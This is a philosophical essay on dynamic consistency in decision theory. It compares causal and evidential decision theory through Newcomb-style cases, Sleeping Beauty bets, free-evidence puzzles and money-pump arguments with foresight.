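Under policy-CDT, an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem can depend on whether she was offered a peppermint two days earlier. In one case, she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday, with the prediction based on the scan. Before Thursday, she would have wanted to commit to taking one box, because the scan would have detected her commitment and the predictor would have put a million dollars in the box. So she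 takes one box. Without the peppermint, her first decision is on Saturday. Committing just before then would gain her nothing, because the scan is already over, so she takes both boxes.

The buyer has a similar difficulty. He makes his first choice on Monday and the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, so judging policies "before the first decision" could mean judging them before or after the prediction. If he judges them on Monday morning, the causal formula still favours buying a box, so he would refuse Monday's offer and buy one on Tuesday. He would then lose 25 cents on average, instead of the certain 20 cents he would lose by accepting Monday's offer. If he judges them on Saturday, he would see that a policy of buying a box would probably lead the seller to leave it empty, and he would refuse both offers.

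We could avoid this by always judging plans from the same point. In cohesive decision theory, the agent uses her initial beliefs, so a peppermint makes no difference. But in the causal version of the theory, the date of the prediction still seems to matter. The best strategy is to take one box if the predictor studies the agent after her birth, because following that strategy affects the prediction, but to take both if the predictor finished a day before the agent was born. It is hard to see why the date should matter more than a peppermint. The evidential version avoids the problem, since a strategy can be evidence about a prediction whenever it was made, but a causalist who adopts that version has given up the core of CDT.

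In their other example, Oesterheld and Conitzer split the buyer's two choices between him and his wife. She decides on Monday whether to pay the 20 cents, and he decides on Tuesday whether to buy a box. They share a bank account, have the same beliefs and use the same decision theory. If they follow ordinary CDT, she pays, for the same reason he would have. Oesterheld and Conitzer say they are unsure what should happen under policy-CDT.

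If a policy covers only one person's choices, the husband faces the single Adversarial Offer, for which policy-CDT has no remedy. He would buy a box, so his wife pays to prevent it. If he had made both choices himself, he would have kept the 20 cents, even though the couple's money, aims and information would have been the same. If a policy can cover both spouses, it should also cover Ann and Ben, who shared the choices in Newcomb Insurance, and presumably any other people who share an aim.

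Meacham sketches an extreme version of this view, in which an agent considers strategies that assign acts to every possible agent and does her own part in the best one. This gives the wife an answer, but it has the same drawback as the advice to the alcoholic. She has to do her part in the best joint plan even if she expects her husband not to do his.

### Intentions that don't bind

DiGiovanni rejects plan-based theories for a more basic reason. He regards a person today and the same person tomorrow as two decision-makers who mostly share their values but have different evidence. If she can bind her later self, she should do so when it helps, and we can explain why without judging whole plans. But an intention is not binding by itself. He compares forming an intention to declaring support for a social norm, which doesn't oblige anyone else to follow it.

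DiGiovanni's main example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but he also discusses Parfit's hitchhiker. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who reads people well will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her there. He sincerely intends to pay, so she rescues him. Once in the city, he is safe whether he pays or not. DiGiovanni quotes Joe Carlsmith's question about such a case. In the desert, the man would have gladly arranged for a bomb to blow off his arm if he didn't pay, so why not skip the bomb and simply pay? To DiGiovanni, this is like asking why the man's mother, if she met them in the city, wouldn't burn $5 when the harmless driver demanded it. She values her son's survival as much as he does, but burning the money would do nothing for it.

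One reply is that the man in the city is choosing a policy of paying drivers who rescue him, rather than a single act. DiGiovanni answers that this policy is best only for someone who doesn't yet know whether he will be rescued. The man does know, so anyone who insists on the policy is assuming that he should ignore what he knows, which is the point in dispute. DiGiovanni accepts that convincing oneself of updateless decision theory in advance might be useful. But he worries that people will overestimate the power of their intentions and bear the burden of a commitment without getting the benefit, because they could always have decided otherwise.

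A better reply uses Gauthier's test, because the man can apply it in the city with everything he now knows. He is better off rescued and paying than if he had never resolved to pay, since he would then still be in the desert. He doesn't have to pretend that his rescue is uncertain or defer to an earlier self whose beliefs are out of date. DiGiovanni can correctly answer that the man would be even better off if he kept his money, so the remaining disagreement is about which comparison should guide him.

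This reply doesn't help the agent whose coin landed tails, because given everything she now knows, she would be better off if she had never planned to pay. DiGiovanni's objection is therefore much stronger against updateless decision theory than against Gauthier.

The objection also has less force in Eve's case. DiGiovanni allows that people usually have good reason to follow through on their intentions, either because they have learned nothing relevant since or because the intention already settled what they would do. Eve knew from the start that each piece would be harmless on its own, so nothing she learns between the first and the millionth changes what she thinks of the next one. A critic who faults her for stopping therefore can't say that she is ignoring new information. He would have to say that each choice should be the best one at the time, which supporters of plans reject.

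### What would settle the matter

One way to try to settle the matter is to see who does better. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes a principle that a rational person never ends up envying someone else's "mere choices". An Eve who has taken every piece envies an Eve who stopped at a million, and the second Eve did nothing that the first couldn't have done. But the post argues that we should distinguish a disposition worth having from a rational act. One of its readers objects that acts only ever arise from dispositions. That may be true, but a disposition worth having can still produce a bad act, as when a habit of trusting people leads someone to trust a swindler.

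Both sides can agree that Eve does better over the whole series if she follows a plan, and does better with each piece if she takes it. To decide which success matters, we already need a view about whether to judge plans or acts. Verbeek draws on a similar argument by David Velleman. If we choose a procedure for making rational choices by asking which one would serve us best, we would already need to know how to make that choice rationally. Verbeek concludes that success has some role in assessing procedures but is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that one is rational.

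Facts about human psychology could narrow the dispute. If people can often settle a later choice by deciding now, as Hedden's grocery shopper does, then a plan is often one long act, and defenders of both views can judge it in the same way. They would still disagree about a person who reopens the question and finds that another act looks better. To settle that disagreement, we would have to know whether making a plan in itself gives her a reason to keep to it.

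Suppose that after the millionth piece Eve finds a note in her pocket telling her to stop. Either she wrote it herself before the first piece, or her sister wrote it with the same aims and information. If Eve has a reason to stop only when the note is her own, then it matters who made the plan, as it does on McClennen's and Gauthier's views, and they need to explain why. If she has the same reason in both cases, then the plan's merit matters instead. That fits Meacham's theory for all possible agents, but it means a single person's sequence of choices has no special status. If neither note gives her a reason to stop, she should take the next piece.

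## Whether rival theories pass the same test

In nearly every case so far, followers of CDT lose money and followers of EDT keep theirs. These cases don't establish that EDT is the better theory, because critics of CDT choose which cases to discuss, and EDT does badly in others. If every theory fails in some sequence of choices, we learn little from a single failure unless we can say which failures matter.

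### Changing one's mind about the boxes

Followers of CDT already change their minds in Newcomb's problem. They would pay to commit themselves to taking one box before the prediction, but they want both boxes after it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the commitment is worth up to $979,000 to a follower of CDT beforehand. Afterwards it only stops her from taking the $1,000 in box A, so she would pay almost $1,000 to get out of it.

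An evidential decision theorist wants to take only one box, both before and after the prediction. But she too changes her mind if both boxes are transparent, a version of the problem that Oesterheld and Conitzer trace to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. The predictor puts the million in box B if it forecasts that she will take only that box even after seeing the million there. Before she looks, committing to one box is strong evidence that she will see the million, so she would pay to commit. Once she has looked, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents. If she sees the million, she takes both boxes, because she then gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

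| | Before the prediction | After the prediction, before she looks | After she looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Commit to one box | Take both | Take both |
| EDT | Commit to one box | Commit to one box | Take both |

Evidential decision theorists have the same problem in Parfit's hitchhiker. Once such a theorist is in the city, paying the driver is no longer evidence that she will rescue him, so he keeps his money.

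Most decision theorists don't regard such reversals as a strong objection to either theory. The causalist can explain that a commitment made before the prediction would have affected what was in the boxes, while one made afterwards can't. The evidentialist can say that her choice was evidence about what was in the boxes only until she looked. Neither reversal guarantees a loss of money, and defenders of a theory that recommends one often rely on this.

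### Harmless and damaging changes

Oesterheld and Conitzer think the change of mind in their two-day case is much worse, for two reasons. First, the buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday loses money for certain. Second, nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that could explain why he sees the purchase differently. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the causalist loses causal control over box B when the predictor examines her. If the boxes are transparent, the evidentialist loses what they call evidential control when she looks, meaning that her choice stops being evidence about the contents. In the two-day case, the seller made her prediction on Sunday, before either offer, so the buyer has neither kind of control to lose between the offers.

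They appeal to a loss of control and not simply to new information, and the difference matters. Someone who cancels a picnic because of a storm warning is usually keeping to her plan, which allowed for bad weather. The evidentialist also planned to leave the thousand behind if she saw a million dollars, but she abandons that plan when she sees the million, even though she has learned nothing the plan hadn't allowed for. Her excuse, if she has one, is that following the plan was a way of getting good news and no longer is.

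The proposal is too easy to satisfy if it is only a rule about dates. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Monday night, after the buyer has decided whether to pay, so that it falls between his two choices. His reasons for paying don't depend on the date of the prediction, so he still pays the 20 cents. Moving the prediction can't have made his payment more sensible, so an event between two choices should excuse a change of mind only if it explains that change. CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem reverses when the prediction is made, but the buyer in the altered sale would have changed his mind with or without the prediction.

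Either reason can also apply without the other. An agent might lose money for certain after an event that explains her change of mind, or she might change her mind without such an event and lose nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't say which reason matters more, and some of the cases against EDT depend on the answer.

### When a choice becomes present

A causalist could argue that something relevant does happen between Monday and Tuesday, because the buyer gains control over a purchase that on Monday was still in the future. Gaining control may justify a new view as much as losing it does.

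This view has some merit. A man who knows his habits can sensibly bet on Monday that he won't go to the gym on Tuesday. But on Tuesday, he shouldn't use those odds to decide whether to go. Someone making a choice has reason to weigh what it would achieve instead of predicting it.

But the buyer changes his opinion about more than his own act. On Monday he thinks that whichever box he buys is probably empty. He thinks so again once he has paid, but not when he chooses the box, though he never learns anything new about what the seller did. A causalist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem doesn't go back and forth like this. Afterwards she expects to find box B empty, but she is still glad she took the $1,000 in the other box.

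Ahmed blames this special perspective for CDT's losses. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, also finds an awkward discrepancy between how causalists value present acts and how they value future ones. He proposes a version of CDT that evaluates plans, which removes the discrepancy in the case Spencer used and satisfies Spencer's Guaranteed Principle there.

In some cases the causalist can better explain the agent's change of mind, because the agent's first step gives her evidence. Schwarz points out that, in Newcomb Insurance with a coin, taking both boxes and betting against the predictor stops looking like the best plan once she has taken both, because she can no longer think she will take one. The buyer can't give this explanation, because he would learn nothing about the boxes by refusing to pay on Monday. The seller never tried to predict that refusal.

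So the buyer changes his mind because the choice is no longer in the future but in the present. This justifies the change only if CDT is right to ignore the evidence that an act provides while the agent is choosing it. A critic who calls the change unjustified assumes that such evidence always counts. Neither the critic nor a defender of CDT can use this point to persuade the other, so the certain loss, which neither disputes, is more useful.

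### Sleeping Beauty

Evidential decision theorists can also lose money for certain, at least if someone interferes with their memory. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention Conitzer's 2015 paper, *A Dutch Book Against Sleeping Beauties who are Evidential Decision Theorists*, which builds on a puzzle in which Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her only on Monday. If it lands tails, he wakes her on Monday, erases her memory of that day, and wakes her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Some philosophers think she should say one half, and others one third.

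A simpler set of bets than Conitzer's shows the danger. On Sunday a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins her $26 on heads and loses her $25 on tails. She thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so she accepts. Each time she wakes, he offers her another bet that wins her $10 on tails and loses her $30 on heads.

Suppose that when she wakes, she gives heads a probability of one third. If she follows EDT, she also treats accepting the bet now as evidence that she accepts it whenever she wakes. On tails she would then win $10 twice, so accepting is worth

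⅔ × $20 − ⅓ × $30 = $3.33

and she accepts.

| | Sunday's bet | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +$26 | −$30 | −$4 |
| Tails | −$25 | +$20 | −$5 |

An evidential decision theorist who says one third would have lost nothing by refusing every bet. A causal decision theorist who also says one third doesn't count the other day's bet as a result of accepting today's. She values today's bet at ⅔ × $10 − ⅓ × $30, an expected loss of $3.33, and refuses it. An evidential decision theorist who says one half also refuses, because she values the waking bets at ½ × $20 − ½ × $30, an expected loss of $5. So these bets exploit the combination of EDT and the answer one third. A Dutch book that works against evidential decision theorists whichever answer they give would need different bets.

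Beauty's loss is as certain as the buyer's, so in that respect it is just as damaging. She also doesn't lose control over anything relevant, since she could never influence the coin and her bets were never evidence about how it would land. But between Sunday and her last bet, she may forget a day, and she can no longer tell which day it is. An evidential decision theorist can reasonably say that a theory of choice isn't to blame for what people do after someone has tampered with their memories, whereas the buyer remembers everything and still pays.

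### Coins and signals

The next case needs no tampering, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Weatherson designed it in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) to answer people who recommend EDT because it makes them richer in Newcomb's problem.

A player sees how a fair coin lands and announces either "Up" or "Down". A demon, who hasn't seen the coin, hears the announcement and tries to guess how the coin landed. Before the game, the demon predicted with near-perfect accuracy what the player would announce on heads and what she would announce on tails. The player's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

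| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone should say Up, and the demon expects this. The theories disagree about tails. If the demon expected Up on tails too, it learns nothing from hearing Up and is surprised to hear Down, and in both cases it guesses at random. The player then averages 34 for Up and 22 for Down. If the demon expected Down on tails, it will take Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails.

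| On tails | Demon expected Up | Demon expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

An evidential decision theorist expects the demon to have foreseen her announcement, so she compares 34 with 44 and says Down. She gets 44 on tails and 40 on heads, an average of 42.

CDT doesn't give a single answer here, because neither announcement is better in both columns. Weatherson finds four kinds of causal theory that treat such a table differently. One agrees with EDT, another permits either announcement, and a third makes the answer depend on how likely the player thought each announcement when she began to deliberate. Gallow and several others defend theories that in effect compare the totals of the two rows. Up has 74 and Down has 66, so a player who follows Gallow says Up on tails as well as on heads. The demon can then only guess at random, and her average is

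(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

If one-boxers' greater wealth showed that EDT must be right, this result would show that it must be wrong. Weatherson instead thinks it is a mistake to rank theories by their followers' average earnings, and he illustrates this by varying the payoff of 400. If that payoff is x, Gallow's followers average (108 + x) ÷ 4, and evidential decision theorists still average 42. Gallow's followers therefore earn more when x is above 60, and evidential decision theorists earn more when x is between 0 and 60. But the player can receive x only on heads, when both theories recommend Up. The theories disagree only on tails, where x doesn't affect what either recommends.

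An evidential decision theorist could add that she does better than her rival on tails, where the two theories disagree, earning 44 while her rival averages 34. She earns less overall because on heads the demon can interpret her announcement but not her rival's. Causal decision theorists make a similar argument about Newcomb's problem.

By Oesterheld and Conitzer's standard, EDT's shortfall is harmless because the player loses nothing. Before the toss, she would have given up as many as 85 units to commit herself to saying Up whatever happened. She changes her mind when she sees that the coin has landed tails, because nothing she does can then be evidence that she will get the 400.

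Weatherson also discusses an earlier case by Ian Wells that is more like the buyer's. At the second of its two steps, a follower of EDT will make a choice that everyone considers bad from the standpoint of the first, so at the first step she pays to prevent herself from making it. A follower of CDT would also pay if she expected to switch to EDT before the second step, just as a follower of EDT would pay on Monday if he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday.

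Ahmed answers that the comparison is unfair. The evidentialist knows that she will follow EDT later and the causalist knows that she will follow CDT, so they start in different situations. Weatherson replies that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where the causalist expects box B to be empty and the evidentialist expects it to be full. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, then the comparison evidentialists like to make in Newcomb's problem is unfair too. The dispute doesn't arise in Weatherson's own game, because on tails the players agree about what they would have done on heads and what the demon would have expected.

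### Turning down free evidence

Leonard Savage and others proved that a person should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a decision, since she can always ignore it. But the proof assumes that looking isn't itself a sign of anything. Without that assumption, both CDT and EDT sometimes imply that people shouldn't look.

*The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) adapts a case from Patrick Maher. Professor Finkelstein has put one quarter in a black box and another in a white box. The agent may bet that the quarter in the black box is heads up. She wins 50 cents if she is right and loses $1 if she is wrong, so she should take the bet only if she thinks heads is more than two-thirds likely. Before she decides, she may look in the white box for free. Finkelstein predicted whether she would look, and he left the black box's quarter heads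 up if he expected her to.

Suppose he is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever she does, and that she initially thinks she is as likely to look as not. Her probability for heads in the black box is then 50 per cent. If she looks, it will rise to 90 per cent on average, perhaps to 95 if the white box's quarter is heads up and to 85 if it isn't. Either way she will take the bet. A causal decision theorist foresees this. But since looking can't turn the quarter over, she estimates the result of that later bet with her present 50 per cent:

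0.5 × $0.50 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25

So she doesn't look, her probability for heads falls to 10 per cent, and she doesn't bet. An evidential decision theorist expects to gain 35 cents from looking and then betting (0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $1), so she looks.

The result reverses if Finkelstein instead leaves the quarter heads up when he expects her *not* to look. The evidential decision theorist now bets without looking, because refusing to look is evidence that the quarter is heads up, as she hopes. The causal decision theorist looks so that she won't make the bet.

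| Quarter lies heads up if he expected her | Causal decision theorist | Evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| to look | Doesn't look or bet: $0 | Looks and bets: 35 cents on average |
| not to look | Looks and doesn't bet: $0 | Bets without looking: 35 cents on average |

Each theory rejects free evidence under one of the rules, but CDT does so because of the same problem that the buyer had. The causalist avoids looking because she disagrees with the bet she would make afterwards. If Finkelstein charged 20 cents for permission not to look, she would pay it under his original rule, though she could have looked and declined the bet for free. Only her own act of looking would have changed her mind about the bet, and looking has no effect on the black box. The evidentialist who refuses to look sticks to her plan to bet without looking, and nobody can be sure that she will lose.

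Dziurosz-Serafinowicz favours a repair that would let causalists look at the evidence before betting. An option is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has chosen it, no alternative seems better by the causal formula. He proves that looking is always ratifiable under certain assumptions, so a theory that rules out only unratifiable options never forbids it when those assumptions hold. The idea of the proof is that an agent who supposes she will look can still make whatever bet she would have made without looking, or a better one if the evidence suggests it.

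Other parts of his paper are less secure. His figures for a 90 per cent predictor are inconsistent, because the probabilities he gives the agent after looking average 60 per cent. He also assumes that looking is evidence about the black box and that not looking isn't. These can't both be true if the agent is unsure whether she will look, because her present probability is an average of her probabilities given that she looks and given that she doesn't. This undermines his example in which she is required to look, but it doesn't affect the proof that she may look.

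The repair causes a problem in other cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that none of the options in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. If the buyer supposes that he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he supposes that he will buy neither, both look worth buying. A theory that forbids unratifiable options would therefore forbid all of his options, including buying nothing.

EDT faces a more embarrassing version of the problem when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the evidentialist can buy a blindfold for $500 before she looks. She expects $990,000 if she wears it, because she will then take one box, and $11,000 if she doesn't, because she will see the contents and take both. So she buys the blindfold. But whatever is in box B, she could have had $500 more by refusing the blindfold, looking, and taking only that box.

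This conflicts with the principle Ahmed used against CDT, that an agent should not make a sequence of choices she knows to be worse than another sequence. But the conflict gives causalists little reason to object to evidentialism, because an evidentialist who takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem already rejects the same principle for single choices.

### Theorems that cover many theories

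One could ask whether any reasonable theory avoids changes of mind, rather than collecting examples against each theory. In his 2018 talk *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, Gerard Rothfus used an example by Brian Skyrms to argue that evidentialists are hardly more consistent over time than the causalists Ahmed had criticised. His 2024 article of the same name proves that, under the assumptions about belief on which the charges against CDT and EDT succeed, every theory that satisfies a pair of attractive postulates is also dynamically inconsistent.

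If the proof is sound, a critic can't reject CDT simply because its followers are dynamically inconsistent and then adopt another theory that keeps both postulates. She has to give up one of the postulates, deny that a rational person could have the beliefs that lead to the inconsistency, or accept that rational people are sometimes dynamically inconsistent.

Rothfus had earlier argued for restricting the agent's beliefs. In his dissertation, which he summarises in his *Academic CV*, he proposes a principle of Autonomy, on which a rational agent takes her acts to be evidence only for what she thinks they can bring about. He proves that causalists who satisfy Autonomy are dynamically consistent, and he gives a method for turning violations into inconsistencies. CDT and EDT also recommend the same acts to agents who satisfy Autonomy, because it rules out the evidence that EDT counts and CDT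 ignores.

Autonomy implies that the buyer in the Adversarial Offer is irrational before he makes any choice, merely for thinking that the box he buys is probably empty. That seems too strong if he has watched the seller predict a thousand other buyers and knows that he is much like them. To be rational, he would have to believe either that he is an exception or that his purchase is no evidence of what the seller predicted. Autonomy makes CDT consistent by supposing that a fully rational person never faces the cases that divide the two theories.

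*Deference and Decision* contains a related result about two other principles. The first is that an agent should never base a choice on the value of events that her evidence rules out. The second is that if she knows what a better-informed version of herself would do, she should do the same now. According to the paper, no theory can satisfy both principles if it agrees with CDT and EDT whenever those two agree. The paper is forthcoming, and PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists it among Rothfus's work.

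Newcomb's problem shows how each theory can violate one of these principles. If the predictor never makes a mistake, the agent's evidence rules out taking both boxes and finding the million, but the causal calculation still includes the $1,001,000 she would get in that event. If the predictor is reliable but fallible, CDT and EDT agree that an agent who had seen inside box B should take both boxes, whatever she saw. An evidential decision theorist who hasn't looked knows that she would take both boxes if she had, but she still takes only one.

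Both principles are appealing, and the results show that every theory of a certain kind gives up something. But giving up one thing may be much worse than giving up another, so the results don't show that the two theories are equally badly off. The term "dynamic inconsistency" covers both the evidentialist who takes an extra $1,000 that she can see and the causalist who pays 20 cents for nothing.

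### A loss that evidentialists avoid

To rank two theories, we need a claim about every case of some kind and a measure of success that doesn't already favour one theory. A single case where one theory does badly isn't enough, because the other side can usually find a case too. Average earnings aren't a neutral measure, since causalists reject them in Newcomb's problem and they count against EDT in Weatherson's game. Nor is it neutral to compare what the agent got with what she would have got from the same boxes, since evidentialists reject that comparison.

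Spencer's definition of exploitation avoids both problems, because it covers only agents who know for certain that they are taking less than they could have had. An evidential decision theorist can't be exploited in this way as long as she remembers what she has learned, updates by conditionalization and correctly foresees her own choices. Suppose some series of choices would bring her $100 for certain. If she reaches the last choice in that series, she can have the $100, so whatever she prefers there is worth at least $100 to her. She values an act at the average of what she expects to follow from it, including her own later choices, so the act that leads to the last choice is also worth at least $100 to her. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so at the start some option is worth at least $100 to her, and she won't choose one that she knows will bring her less.

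The reasoning fails for CDT when it moves back from Tuesday to Monday. On Monday, the buyer values Tuesday's choice at minus 25 cents, even though he could refuse both boxes on Tuesday and lose nothing. An evidential decision theorist never values a future choice at less than the lowest value it could have for her when she makes it.

This gives EDT an advantage over orthodox CDT. Rothfus's theorem doesn't undermine that advantage, because it concerns inconsistency, not exploitation. The other cases are also consistent with it. The evidentialist who buys the blindfold gives up $500, but no series of choices would have guaranteed her as much as she expects to receive. Beauty is certain to lose money, but she forgets things, and her credence doesn't move from one half to one third by conditionalization.

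The advantage is only over orthodox CDT. A resolute agent who picks the best whole plan at the outset can't be exploited either, because the plans she considered would include one that guarantees her $100. An updateless agent can be exploited, since she pays $100 in the counterfactual mugging even if she first hears about the coin after it has landed tails.

A causalist can also accept this and deny that exploitation is a sign of irrationality, as Spencer does. She then has to explain why it isn't, and she can't do so by saying that every theory has the same problem, because EDT doesn't have it under the conditions stated. One of those conditions is that the agent correctly foresees what she will do later. An evidential decision theorist who is wrong about that can pass up a guaranteed $100 at the first step because she expects to make a choice at the second step that she doesn't end up making.

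## What must be assumed about later choices

An agent who is wrong about her own later choices can do badly under any theory. A theory of single choices only ranks the options she has now. To test such a theory on a sequence, a critic has to add assumptions about what she expects to choose later, and if the result is bad, one of those assumptions may be at fault. Defenders of the money pump argument, in which a series of trades supposedly ruins anyone with cyclic preferences, have had to change their assumptions more than once.

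### The professor and the dean

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends expected utility theory, opens with a professor and three job contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, since each gives her more prestige for slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

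She currently holds A. In a simple version of the pump, the dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A at a price of $20. The last swap would leave her with contract A and $20 less, which we can call A⁻. Gustafsson assumes that if she prefers A to B at all, she would pay some amount to get A instead of B, so we can suppose she prefers A⁻ to B.

A myopic chooser judges each offer as if it were her only choice. She likes every trade, so she accepts all three and pays $20 to end up with the contract she started with.

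A naive chooser compares whole plans, but for every contract she could aim for, there is another she prefers, so she needs an extra rule for deciding which plans are acceptable. Under the rule Gustafsson tries out, an option is unacceptable only if she prefers some alternative both to it and to everything it beats. This excludes A⁻, because she prefers A both to A⁻ and to B, the only contract that A⁻ beats. The rule allows A, B and C, so she may set out to get B. But once she holds B, she can no longer get A for free, and she pays for A⁻.

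A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last offer. She knows that if she holds B, she will pay for A⁻. Swapping C for B would therefore leave her with A⁻, and she prefers C, so she would stop at C. She also prefers C to A, so she makes the first swap and refuses the next, and the dean gets nothing.

Her preferences are the same in all three cases, so they don't cost her money by themselves. Many philosophers concluded that foresight stops the money pump. One of them was Wlodek Rabinowicz, until 1997, when he found a version that foresight doesn't stop.

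### Repeated offers

The revised pump, which Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), presents, relies on a persistent exploiter. If the professor refuses a trade, the dean offers it again. Suppose he makes three offers in all. She will accept the last one whatever it is, since she always likes the next trade. Working backwards from there, she faces these choices:

| Offer | If she accepts, she ends with | If she refuses, she ends with |
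|---|---|---|
| Second, when she holds C | A⁻ | B |
| Second, when she still holds A | B | C |
| First | A⁻ | B |

She prefers the result of accepting in every row, so she accepts all three offers and pays $20 for A, although she could have kept it for free by refusing each time.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out a weakness in this reasoning. The reasoning assumes that she would choose rationally even after an irrational choice, and that she would still trust herself to do so. Suppose she thinks that if she took C and then refused B, she would foolishly refuse B again. If she took C, she would then be choosing between A⁻ and C at the second offer, and would end up with C. Refusing C at the start would get her B, which she prefers to C, so she refuses the first offer and never pays. The mistake she predicts would come only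 after she had wrongly accepted that offer, and it is hard to see why a rational person must trust herself after a mistake.

A pump avoids the problem if every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the sequence. Gustafsson gives one that begins with the payment. The dean first offers to leave her with A for good if she pays $20. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B, and if she refuses that, he offers to swap A for C. He makes no more offers once she accepts one.

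Suppose she could reach the offer of C without having made an irrational choice. She would then choose rationally and take C. But knowing this, she should already have taken B, which she prefers to C, so she can't have reached the offer of C rationally. Now suppose she could rationally reach the offer of B. She would take it, and knowing this, she should have paid the $20, because she prefers A⁻ to B. So she has to pay at the start. The argument assumes only that she is rational, and trusts herself to be, at points she can reach without making an irrational choice.

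The buyer's payment on Monday has the same form. Paying ends the sequence, and so does buying a box on Tuesday. If he could rationally refuse to pay, he would still be rational on Tuesday and, if CDT is right, he would buy a box. Since he expects to lose 25 cents by buying one, he should have paid 20 cents to avoid that loss. His defender therefore can't say that he should stop trusting himself once he has refused to pay, and has to question either whether it is rational to buy a box on Tuesday or how the buyer, on Monday, should value that purchase.

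### What the pump still assumes

The professor knows all the offers in advance, and her preferences never change. Gustafsson also assumes separability, so an earlier resolution to keep A can't affect what she should do later. Finally, he distinguishes two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference. Without this restriction, she might refuse to pay because she prefers B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A for nothing". Gustafsson argues that it isn't rational to care whether she could have kept A for nothing, and that if we could describe outcomes as finely as we liked, we could make any sequence of choices look rational.

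Someone who shares Hedden's view will object that the professor can't make her later self refuse the other offers, so keeping A for free isn't an option for her. Gustafsson agrees that it is rational for her to pay, given her preferences. But he criticises those preferences, which he says prevent her from getting the better result.

That reply is persuasive only if nothing else in the argument could be at fault. McClennen would fault separability, since a resolute professor could keep A. Rabinowicz agrees that she couldn't then be exploited, at least if she can make a reasonable choice when all three contracts are on offer together. But he denies that rationality requires her to be resolute. He suggests judging the rationality of acts one at a time, and concludes that the pump doesn't by itself show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

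He also describes how a sensible person might come to have such preferences. Each time someone takes a short cut across a lawn, they save time and do no visible damage, so one more crossing always seems worthwhile. But many crossings would ruin the lawn, and the person would rather never have crossed it than have that happen. The claim that these preferences are irrational needs an argument, and the money pump gives one only to people who accept its other assumptions.

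### Predicting an act while deciding on it

A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later, but it is less clear that she can predict what she is about to do now. Isaac Levi, a philosopher of decision theory, doubted that an agent can assign probabilities to acts she is still deliberating about. His doubt is understandable, because if the choice is really open, the act depends on her in a way that tomorrow's weather doesn't. We also couldn't discover her probability by offering her a bet, because she could win by doing whatever she had bet on.

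The doubt could undermine versions of CDT in which an agent takes account of her own inclinations. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) describes one way of doing this, called dynamic deliberation.

1. The agent works out the causal value of each option from her present beliefs.
2. She becomes more confident that she will choose the option that looks best.
3. She treats this as evidence and adjusts her other beliefs.
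4. She repeats these steps until nothing changes.

One example is the man who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo to avoid Death. As he leans towards Aleppo, he grows more confident that Death is there, so Damascus looks better. He settles when he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and is then indifferent between them. Solomon acknowledges that this process requires people to assign probabilities to their own acts, and relies on James Joyce's 2002 reply to Levi to defend doing so.

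Levi's doubt affects the other calculations in the buyer's case less. On Tuesday, the orthodox causal formula needs only the buyer's probabilities for what the seller predicted. On Monday, he predicts Tuesday's purchase but isn't yet deciding whether to make it. If he were choosing a plan for both days, he would be deciding that too, and on Levi's view he couldn't also predict it. So Levi's doubt makes it harder to combine foresight with judging whole plans.

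### Beliefs before and after deliberation

Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate what the buyer will do on Tuesday from the beliefs he has before he takes his own decision into account. At least one box then looks like a good purchase, so he buys one. Schwarz thinks CDT should instead use the beliefs the buyer has when he chooses. A choice then has to be ratifiable, meaning that it looks best once he has made it. None of his options is ratifiable, so Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided.

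Schwarz claims that the loss disappears if the seller can't foresee what the buyer will end up doing. Suppose he hesitates between the two boxes and she can only guess which one he will take. The box he takes will hold $3 half the time, so he expects to gain 50 cents (0.5 × $3 − $1). He has no reason to pay on Monday, and he does better than an evidential decision theorist, who gains nothing.

But this changes the case, because both parties are supposed to believe that the seller is right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose she is that accurate even about an undecided buyer, and that when she is wrong, she has predicted he would take the other box. While he is evenly divided, he thinks each box is as likely as not to hold the money, so buying either seems to be worth 50 cents. But he knows that whichever box he ends up with will probably be empty, so staying undecided is worth minus 25 cents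 to him. Buying either box looks better than staying undecided, so indecision isn't stable either.

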